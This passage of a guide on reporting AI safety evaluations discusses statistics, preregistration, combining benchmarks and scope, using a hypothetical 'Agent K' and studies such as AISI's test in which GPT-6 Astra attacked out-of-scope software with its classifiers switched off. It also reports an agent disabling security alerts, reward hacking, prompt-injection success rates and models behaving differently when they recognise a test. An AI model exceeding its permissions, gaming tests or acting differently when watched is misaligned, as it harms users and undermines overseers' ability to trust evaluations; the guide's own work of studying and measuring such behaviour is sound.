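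Leaving the runs out gave the least certain estimate, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. It removed all the data for several long tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on long tasks because they show where the model starts to fail. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR published all three figures and said it considers none of them a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is a good way to handle a result that depends on one decision about exclusions. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have seen a precise-looking number and had no reason to doubt it.

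### Both arms, and the planned outcome first

When a claim needs a comparison group, reporting a rate without one can lead readers to infer an effect that the evaluation did not find. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks, 153 beginners attempted five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

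The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). It would have been true to report only that about one beginner in 20 completed the core tasks with the help of AI, but readers would not have known that a similar share did so without it.

The pattern is similar for growing cells, one of the core tasks. With language models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% with the internet alone. The first figure might alarm a reader who did not know the second. The difference had a P value of 0.059, so if language models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the researchers' 5% limit.

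This result also depends on whether the analysis includes the 25 people who left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. Without them, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025), but with them the difference was not significant. Hong and colleagues included everyone in their main analysis, as they had planned, and reported the smaller group as supporting evidence. They were less careful in their discussion, where they wrote that access to language models "did improve" performance on this task. They have some further evidence for this, because the group with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average.

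The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but completion was much rarer, so the trial was too small. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from language models.

The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that there is some benefit. The estimate is useful because it draws on more data than the main outcome. But analysts who choose a model after seeing the data can try several, and readers can't know what they would have reported if this one had shown no benefit. The abstract rightly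 gives the planned comparison first, with both groups' rates, and then the 1.42, with its interval and the label "post-hoc". A headline that AI makes beginners 1.4 times as successful would leave out the planned comparison, the interval and the label, which readers need to judge the claim.

### The best of 27 versions

Leaving out a whole group can distort a result more than leaving out a few runs. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model and released only one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

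As with choosing the best of several prompts, publishing only the highest score selects for luck, because each score comes from a limited number of votes. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. They also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by a large amount, because it used an arbitrary spread of scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about the size of that increase. A summary gives about 100 points from ten versions, and the text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena estimated the real effect at about 11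 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to disappear as new votes came in.

Much of the disagreement depends on how precise each score is. The two identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 21 points too high on average. With a standard error of five points, the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high, which matches LMArena's figure. Collecting more votes per version reduces the error. Scoring the chosen version on new votes removes the bias, because luck in the first round does not carry over to the second.

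Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena was right that private testing can help a company find its best model, and that a published policy had allowed it since March 2024. But fresh votes correct only the released model's score. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply had avoided the main point, which was that companies could withdraw the other versions without publishing their scores. The public then cannot tell whether a good result is typical of a company's models or one success among 27 attempts.

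The current rules address the first problem more than the second. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. If a company tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

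An evaluator outside the leaderboard can follow a stricter version of these rules. The report should state how many versions, prompts, conditions and outcomes the evaluator tested, and give a result for each, even if only in an appendix. If the evaluator selected a version because of its score, they should run it again before putting its score in the summary. Publishing only Agent K's 0.5% rate without internet access would be selective reporting, even though the figure is correct.

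### What a registered plan prevents

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan, or storing it where it can't be altered, before seeing the results. Anyone can then compare the plan with the publication and spot selective reporting. If the plan names the share of scored runs as the main result but the report gives the share of tasks, the evaluator has to explain the change. Under CONSORT, trial reports should give the registry, the registration number and date, and the place where readers can find the full analysis plan.

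For Agent K, a short plan would have settled most of the questions in this section:

> The main result is the share of runs with at least one unauthorised action, reported separately for runs with and without internet access. Each task gets five runs. Runs that reach the time limit stay in the denominator, and a reviewer checks their transcripts for unauthorised actions up to that point. The evaluator repeats a run only if the harness crashes. The evaluator will not report an overall rate, and will not add runs after the first results are known.

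An evaluator who keeps adding runs until the rate looks acceptable will eventually get an acceptable rate by chance. If more runs may be necessary, the plan can state in advance when the evaluator will add them and how many.

Plans often have to change. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded that the test would have been unreliable. They also lowered the threshold for successfully producing the virus to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold. Both changes came before the analysts knew which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour one group. Evaluators can do the same by hiding the name of the system in each transcript until they have settled the rules for scoring and exclusion.

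Preregistration doesn't fix a poor plan. If the plan for Agent K had been to report only an overall rate, following it would have produced the same misleading 2%. Preregistration also doesn't guarantee that the results will be published, although a public registration at least shows that the test existed. Registering a plan after the runs are finished is easier in AI evaluation than in medicine, because a medical trial takes months or years, while an evaluator can finish hundreds of runs in an afternoon and register the plan the next day. The dates in the run logs are the best evidence that the plan came first.

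A report should include unexpected findings even if they fall outside the plan. UK AISI set out to compare two cyber ranges and found attempts to deceive real people. No plan for that comparison would have included a rate of such attempts, but the finding mattered far more than the original question. The report should identify such a finding as unplanned, and a new test designed to measure the behaviour can then establish how common it is.

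### Small cohorts and many comparisons

With few runs, a percentage suggests more precision than the data contain. One event in 12 runs is 8.3%, and one more event would double it. These rules help with cohorts of fewer than about 30 runs:

- Give the count first, as in "1 of 12 runs", and add the Wilson interval, which here is about 1% to 35%.
- For zero events, use the exact formula, because the rule of three overstates the limit in very small samples. With ten runs, it gives 30% instead of 26%.
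- Do not rank small cohorts against each other unless the interval for the difference excludes zero.
- Keep every small cohort in the table. Merge cohorts only if the plan called for it or if the report also shows them separately.

Evaluators are most tempted to merge groups when a small group has a bad result. Combining Agent K's 100 runs with internet access and its 400 runs without it gives a larger sample and a narrower confidence interval, but it hides the bad result in the runs with internet access, which is the most important one.

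When an evaluation has many cohorts, some will also look unusual by chance. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4% of runs under every condition, and the evaluator tests ten conditions with 50 runs each. On average, the worst condition will show just over four violations, a rate of more than 8%. There is also a 75% chance that at least one condition will show none. A critic or the agent's developer could then publish only the condition that supports their view.

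With 20 comparisons and no real differences, a 5% limit on the P value gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a P value below 0.25%. Hong and colleagues chose not to adjust for their four individual tasks, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. The correction would have lowered their limit to 1.25%, and the result for growing cells would not have met it, even after excluding the 25 people who left early or were often absent.

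Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If the evaluator will report any difference found among 20 cohorts, a correction is necessary. If the evaluator planned a single main comparison, it needs no correction, and the evaluator can report the others as exploratory results with their intervals. In both cases, the report should state how many comparisons the evaluator made.

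Strict corrections for multiple comparisons are less suitable when testing for dangerous behaviour, because they reduce false alarms but also make real problems harder to detect. If one of ten conditions shows a high violation rate but misses the corrected significance threshold, rerunning that condition with new tasks is better than dismissing the result. The new runs were not selected for their high rate, so their rate is the one to publish as the estimate for that condition, alongside the original results for all ten.

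## Does the verdict cover the whole agent or one behaviour?

Agent K's two rates, 8% with internet access and 0.5% without, both measure unauthorised actions. An agent that always stayed within its permissions could still lie to users, leak private data or help someone plan an attack. The draft's first sentence, "Agent K is safe", implies that it does none of these things, but the evaluator tested only for unauthorised actions.

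### Four levels of claim

Claims about an agent's behaviour can be narrow or broad, and the broader ones need additional kinds of evidence:

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour in one condition | The agent took unauthorised actions in 8% of runs with internet access | Varied tasks in that condition, enough runs, and labels that people have checked |
| One behaviour across conditions | The agent rarely takes unauthorised actions | A separate result for each condition that might matter, such as tools, permissions, length of task and deliberate attacks |
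| An agent across many behaviours | The agent meets our safety criteria | A list of behaviours, a result for each, and a rule for combining them |
| An agent in real use | Customers can rely on the agent | Records of real work, or evidence that test results predict it |

Real use is the hardest to cover. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known failures, monitoring of real work, and auditor agents that look for new failures by changing the tasks. Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts too and disabled them. But monitors miss some failures, and work inside OpenAI may not resemble customers' work.

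Fixed tests can support a claim about real use if someone has compared their results with real use. In one OpenAI study, some models respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests, but the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production. A test like that can support a comparison between models, but it can't show how often they respect warnings in real use.

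### One failure can refute "never"

If a person confirms even one of Agent K's ten flags, the claim that it never takes unauthorised actions is false. No number of clean runs could prove that claim, because they could all miss a rare violation. Even if all 500 scored runs had been clean, they wouldn't show that Agent K is safe, because they also contain no evidence about behaviours the evaluator didn't look for.

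When a language model flags a failure, a person has to confirm it by first ruling out a false alarm or a faulty test, and then trying to reproduce the behaviour. If it does not happen again, the original failure still counts, but the behaviour is probably rare.

One failure disproves the claim that an agent never breaks a rule, but not the claim that it rarely does. An agent with a single violation in 10,000 runs may still be very reliable. A critic who called it unsafe on that evidence alone would repeat the draft's mistake in the opposite direction.

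### How much a clean result is worth

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result without failures should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities. The system produces harmful outputs either at a rate p or at half that rate, which Kaur treats as acceptable. After n independent prompts without a harmful output, the evaluator multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

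[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With p at 1% and 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, this comes to 0.073, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. With p at 0.1% it comes to 0.77, and the clean result hardly matters. Kaur turns the formula into a ladder of claims, with the number of clean prompts each one needs:

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
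| The rate is below a calculated upper limit | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the evaluator needs the last row. For very rare harms, Kaur concludes that no benchmark of practical size is enough and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

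One of Kaur's main findings seems to contradict the asymmetry between failures and passes. With p at 1% and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the lower rate. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the system only if p is below about 0.27%.

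Kaur separately considers whether a system is capable of a behaviour at all. Kaur says one reproduced failure is strong evidence that it is, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it isn't, however many prompts were run. The second claim is true only of rare behaviour, because a system that misbehaves in 1% of its responses would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time.

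The ladder also supports a weaker conclusion than the word "acceptable" suggests. With p at 1%, 458 clean prompts favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but a system with a 0.5% rate still produces about 50 harmful outputs in 10,000 requests. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary use.

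A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would break into a faulty system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they try once and fail, the odds that the system is faulty fall by a factor of nine. If they would instead break into acceptable systems 85% of the time, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. The team's success rate against faulty systems is 90% in both cases, so readers also need its success rate against acceptable systems to judge how much evidence a failed attack provides. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses when attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety.

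The testers can estimate their success rate by first attacking a system known to have the fault. They have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because they choose each prompt based on the previous answers.

### Why two sound results may not combine

Evaluators often combine results from different studies to support a broad claim. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported results may not support the conclusion people draw from combining them.

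In an invented example, one study shows that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the legal texts. Another shows that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a product that searches for cases itself. The product's search misses an important case for 20% of requests, so a fifth of the memos are defective. Both studies' results are correct, but the first never tested the search, and the lawyers in the second looked only for made-up citations. A reader who multiplied the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of missed errors would wrongly conclude that only one final memo in 1,000 is wrong.

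Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing what the two studies evaluated, which cases they used, what conditions they set, what outcome they recorded, and what period they covered. Where the studies differ, the evaluator needs evidence that the difference does not matter.

Even if all five match, the combined result can be wrong. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos for the same requests. The system with the lower benchmark score makes 90 errors, mostly made-up citations, and reviewers catch 87. The system with the higher score makes 10 errors, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch three. Overall, reviewers catch 90 of 100 errors. Applying that 90% rate to the higher-scoring system would predict one uncaught error, but there are seven.

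Reynolds's main argument holds, since one counterexample is enough to show that sound results need not combine into a sound overall verdict. It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice, because most of the examples are invented. In the one real example, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools searched trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

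The comparison is hard to apply strictly because no two studies match in every respect, so someone who knows the field has to decide which differences matter. Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity already allow for the principle, and offers the five-point comparison as a practical way to apply it.

Testing the whole process directly, which Reynolds calls replacement, is often better. Agent K's evaluator could give the released build a sample of customers' tasks, leave the usual monitoring on, and count the violations that get through. The count would support a claim about those customers' work, even if nobody knew how the benchmark results related to that work.

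### Ten behaviours that each fail in 1% of tasks

Results for different behaviours are also difficult to combine. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and each of ten bad behaviours occurs in ten of them, or 1%. That makes 100 failures, but the number of tasks with at least one failure depends on how they overlap:

| How the failures overlap | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---:|
| All ten behaviours occur in the same tasks | 1% |
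| The behaviours are independent | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% |
| No two behaviours occur in the same task | 10% |

The share of tasks with at least one failure is between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, and assuming independence gives only one possible value in that range. An agent that loses track of its instructions may exceed its permissions and leak data in the same task, so the failures would overlap more than chance predicts. To measure the overlap, the evaluator has to check every run for all ten behaviours, because separate benchmarks with different tasks can't show which failures occur together.

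Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists results for 17 benchmarks separately. Its figures for chemical and biological misuse are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. For reward hacking, the figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. For prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, it is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, that chance was 94.3%, which would be about 17% per attack if the attacks were independent. Because these figures measure different things, their average would have no clear meaning.

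Not every model has a result for every benchmark, either. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. The tracker's front page gives three results for each of the newest models, and they average 6.6% for Gemini 4 Neon and 22.1% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But Neon's three include chemical and biological misuse, while Hydrogen's include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulating users). The only benchmark the two sets share is reward hacking, where Neon's rate is 8.0% and Hydrogen's is 18.6%. Neon still does better, but the gap is 10.6 percentage points rather than 15.5.

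The best model also depends on the behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, at 0.8%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, at 2.3%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, so a buyer who chose a company by its best result could end up with one of the worst agents for the work.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Even for a single behaviour, the evaluator may have chosen the wrong measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A refusal rate can be a poor substitute, because a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but fail people who need help. Ryan quotes Anthropic in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* as saying, "When a user is in crisis,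 simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose an evaluator sends two models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests about computer security. The first model refuses all 200. The second refuses 97 of the harmful requests and answers 95 of the harmless ones. The first refuses more of the harmful requests, but it is useless to a security team. Whether the second is safe enough depends on what it revealed in the three harmful answers. The report should give the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, because how many unnecessary refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer is a value judgement.

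A refusal rate measured on single questions can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives an Anthropic example in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless by itself. Anthropic has another model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

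Failing a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply produces higher failure rates than scoring each reply separately. If 2% of replies are inappropriate and the failures are independent, 18% of conversations with ten replies will fail.

### When an overall verdict is justified

Buyers and regulators still need overall verdicts because they have to accept or reject a whole system. If the evaluator provides only a list of rates, readers will combine them into a verdict themselves, usually knowing less about the tests than the evaluator does. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that companies hosting an open-weight model want to know that "it has reasonable alignment built in".

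Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason. The company can't publish safety evidence that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users, so it gives outside evaluators access to that evidence and has them share their conclusions. Readers can't combine results they aren't allowed to see, so they have to rely on the evaluators' verdict.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, a recent attempt at an overall score. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, and measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This avoids the main fault of a plain refusal rate, which doesn't penalise models for refusing harmless requests. But a high score is no evidence that an agent will stay within its permissions, and a buyer who sees only the index's name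 may assume that it is. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the index also incorporates a risk classification that Nvidia and Microsoft developed. Both companies make AI models, so buyers should check which risks the classification includes.

To justify an overall verdict, the evaluator first needs to state which behaviours the verdict covers. OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6.2 are a possible starting point. They test separately whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users, take improper actions, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or violate the company's rules for model behaviour. The list of behaviours will differ between a coding agent and a customer service agent.

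The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the results, chosen before seeing them. Under a strict rule, the agent passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below a set limit for every behaviour and condition, with lower limits for more serious harms. Strict rules reject some acceptable agents. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. More runs per test can reduce this problem. Averaging the results avoids it but can hide a serious fault, because nine behaviours at 0% and one at 30% have the same average as ten behaviours at 3%.

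Whatever rule decides the verdict, the worst result belongs next to it, with the condition in which it occurred and the result of a repeat test. A buyer can then judge whether the worst result matters for the intended use. For example, an agent that is weak against prompt injection may be acceptable for work on a company's own files but not for reading email from strangers.

Even a careful assessment can miss behaviours. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and broadly agreed with it, but noted some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there were others. "Meets these ten criteria" is therefore a better verdict than "safe", because it does not cover untested behaviours. The verdict should also name the systems it covers. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research,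 it stated that the conclusions applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Testing the sentence "Agent K is safe"

Every sentence that reports a result should answer four questions. The two sentences of the draft do badly:

| Question | "Agent K is safe." | "It took unauthorised actions in 2% of tests." |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | A name that two builds share | The same name |
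| Did what? | No behaviour | Took unauthorised actions, according to a language model |
| How often? | No rate | 2%, which combines 8% and 0.5% |
| Under which conditions? | None, so readers may assume all | None |

A figure can seem to show how often a behaviour occurs without giving the rate readers need. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of responses, out of 1,640, that were worse than the refusal. That rate would have been more useful because users receive individual responses.

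Comparisons have to identify both systems and the tests. As Anthropic explains, "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. Readers can't tell what improved unless the predecessor is named and the evaluations are listed.

The draft's second sentence can pass the test after some changes:

> In 8 of 100 scored runs, the 1 May build of Agent K, with internet access and medium reasoning effort, took an action that a language model judged unauthorised.

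A verdict limited to what was tested can report the 2 of 400 runs without internet access. No rewording can justify "Agent K is safe", because the evaluator looked for only one kind of behaviour. The evaluator should delete that claim, or test the released build for a stated list of behaviours and give a verdict on those.

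## What does the result not show?

The corrected sentence about Agent K gives a build, a setting, a behaviour and a count, but readers still can't tell whether the agent would do the same in Spanish, with a tool the evaluator never gave it, or for a customer who tells it to hurry. The report needs a scope statement that lists the conditions behind the result and what is unknown outside those conditions.

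Seven kinds of limit are common:

| Limit | Likely effect on the result | Example of a sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Untested languages, tools or users | Unknown | "All tasks were in English, and the agent had only a browser and a command line." |
| Little time or access | Misses rare or slow behaviour | "The evaluator had four working days and could not see the model's reasoning." |
| Weak elicitation | The system can probably do more | "The agent had one attempt per task, so the score is a lower bound on its ability." |
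| Safeguards off, or on | Off: more harm than users would see. On: little evidence about the model alone | "The evaluator switched off the misuse filters that protect the public product." |
| Simulated surroundings | Could go either way | "Language models played every website and person the agent dealt with." |
| A test that is too easy or too short | Hides the system's upper limit | "The agent solved every task, so the test cannot show what it would fail." |
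| Later changes to the system | Could go either way | "The result applies to the 1 May build only." |

A useful statement of a result's limits gives a specific fact about the test. "Results may not generalise" is true of every evaluation, so it gives the reader no information. AISI includes two limits in the caption of a chart about cyber tasks, where it describes the results as the average success rate on 70 tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

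### Which languages, users and requests

A test supports claims only about the kinds of cases it includes. RealityTest, an AISI benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, covers five languages in text and speech. A good result would be no evidence about a sixth language, and an average over the five could hide a bad result in one.

Evaluators also choose requests because they are difficult. The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The choice of requests can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) with prompts written to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be expected to refuse fewer of them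 than GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's lead may be smaller on new attacks.

Test conditions can change within a single document. OpenAI ran the main safety tests without system-level safeguards, but ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. A reader who compares the two tables is therefore comparing different kinds of system.

### When a capability score is a lower bound

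A capability score is a lower bound on what a system can do, provided that the score didn't come from cheating and the tasks were sound. More attempts, more tokens or better tools can reveal abilities that the test missed. AISI found that raising the limits on computing power changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the field appeared to be advancing.

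A lower bound on a system's abilities is good evidence that it can do something dangerous but poor evidence that it can't. To support a claim that it can't, the evaluator should run the tasks at several token budgets. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with one million tokens, 28% with five million and 35% with 25 million. The score is still rising, so the evaluator should report that the agent solves 35% of tasks and would probably solve more with a larger budget. If the last two scores were the same, the evaluator could say that a larger budget alone no longer helped.

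In late 2026, AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said the results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

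A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The result is therefore a minimum for an attacker who already has that access. An attacker outside the network would have to get in first, and the test did not measure whether the models could do this. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Zero Energy was also too easy for the newest models, although AISI had expected the test to remain challenging through 2026. Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). They can't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it, or which of the two Astra models is more capable, although GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper.

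Propensity rates are not lower bounds in this sense, because a change in the instructions can move them in either direction.

### What AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra permits

A September 2026 test shows how far a result can be from the product people use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI gave OpenAI's models simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI measured how often a model attacked open-source software outside the permitted targets. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so the agents could not reach any real system.

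GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never reached that stage, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

The 23-point gap between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. AISI had a model write 100 scenarios, set aside ten that had most often produced the behaviour for closer study, and ran each of the other 90 five times to measure behaviour across the whole range. Even if five runs of a scenario gave no more information than one, the margin of error on the gap would be only about 11 points either way.

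The 29.2% figure is much harder to apply elsewhere. The model that wrote the scenarios had been told what kinds of situation tend to bring out the behaviour. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such actions, to see what the tested model would do without them. The instructions also affected the results. In the ten scenarios kept for closer study, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 after AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope."

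| Conclusion about GPT-6 Astra | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| Without its classifiers, it sometimes attacks forbidden targets in simulated security challenges | Yes |
| It does so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same challenges | Yes, but the cause is uncertain |
| The public product does this in 29% of tasks | No. The scenarios were provocative and the classifiers were off |
| The public product's safeguards prevent it | Not tested. AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much of it |
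| It exceeds its permissions more often than Sol in all kinds of work | No. The test covered one kind of work |
| Companies should also isolate and monitor agents based on it | Yes, as a precaution |

OpenAI reached an apparently opposite result. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be correct, since an agent may behave better in ordinary coding and worse when it is stuck on a hacking challenge. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

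A fair one-sentence report of AISI's finding would be:

GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage of an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs did not include OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and they used simulated challenges written to provoke this behaviour.

A test of the public product with its safeguards on shows what customers are exposed to, but not what the model would do if a filter failed.

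### Systems that recognise a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main possible limitation of its Astra result. An agent that works out that its surroundings are fake may behave differently from one that believes they are real. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave the simulation as its justification for attacking. But its reasoning was not reliable. Souly and colleagues describe a case in which Astra decided that a code was fake because it had 63 characters, when the code had 64. Astra also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

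In this case, awareness of being tested may have increased the harmful behaviour, because an agent that thinks nothing is real has less reason to hold back. Awareness can also reduce such behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, while adding such reasoning decreased it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test makes a system look safer than it is, or that it makes the system look more dangerous.

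Reading the transcripts is not enough to find out whether a system recognised the test, because the system may not say so. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations. In a different evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that silent recognition is far more common than stated recognition, but the figures come from different tests, so the size of the gap is unclear. Agents can also find clues in the computing environment used for the test. One agent that AISI ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, identified the organisation by name.

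### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect on behaviour directly, without first settling what the system noticed. For a behaviour P, let P_T be its average score under test-like conditions and P_D its average score on the same tasks under conditions that resemble ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

ED[P] = P_T − P_D

A model has no single ED, because each behaviour has its own. Suppose Agent K took unauthorised actions in 8% of runs that looked like a test and 12% of runs that looked like customers' work. Its ED for unauthorised actions would be −4 percentage points, so the test understated the problem.

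To compare behaviours measured on different scales, the researchers divide by the typical spread of the scores:

nED = ED / (σ_pool + ε), with σ_pool = √((σ_T² + σ_D²)/2)

where σ_T² and σ_D² are the variances of the scores under the two sets of conditions, and ε is a small number, between 0.001 and 0.01, that prevents division by almost zero. If every run scores 0 or 1, Agent K's nED would be about −0.13. By the usual conventions that is a very small effect, even though violations would be half as common again in real work. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the plain ED as well, and for rates of harm it is the more useful figure.

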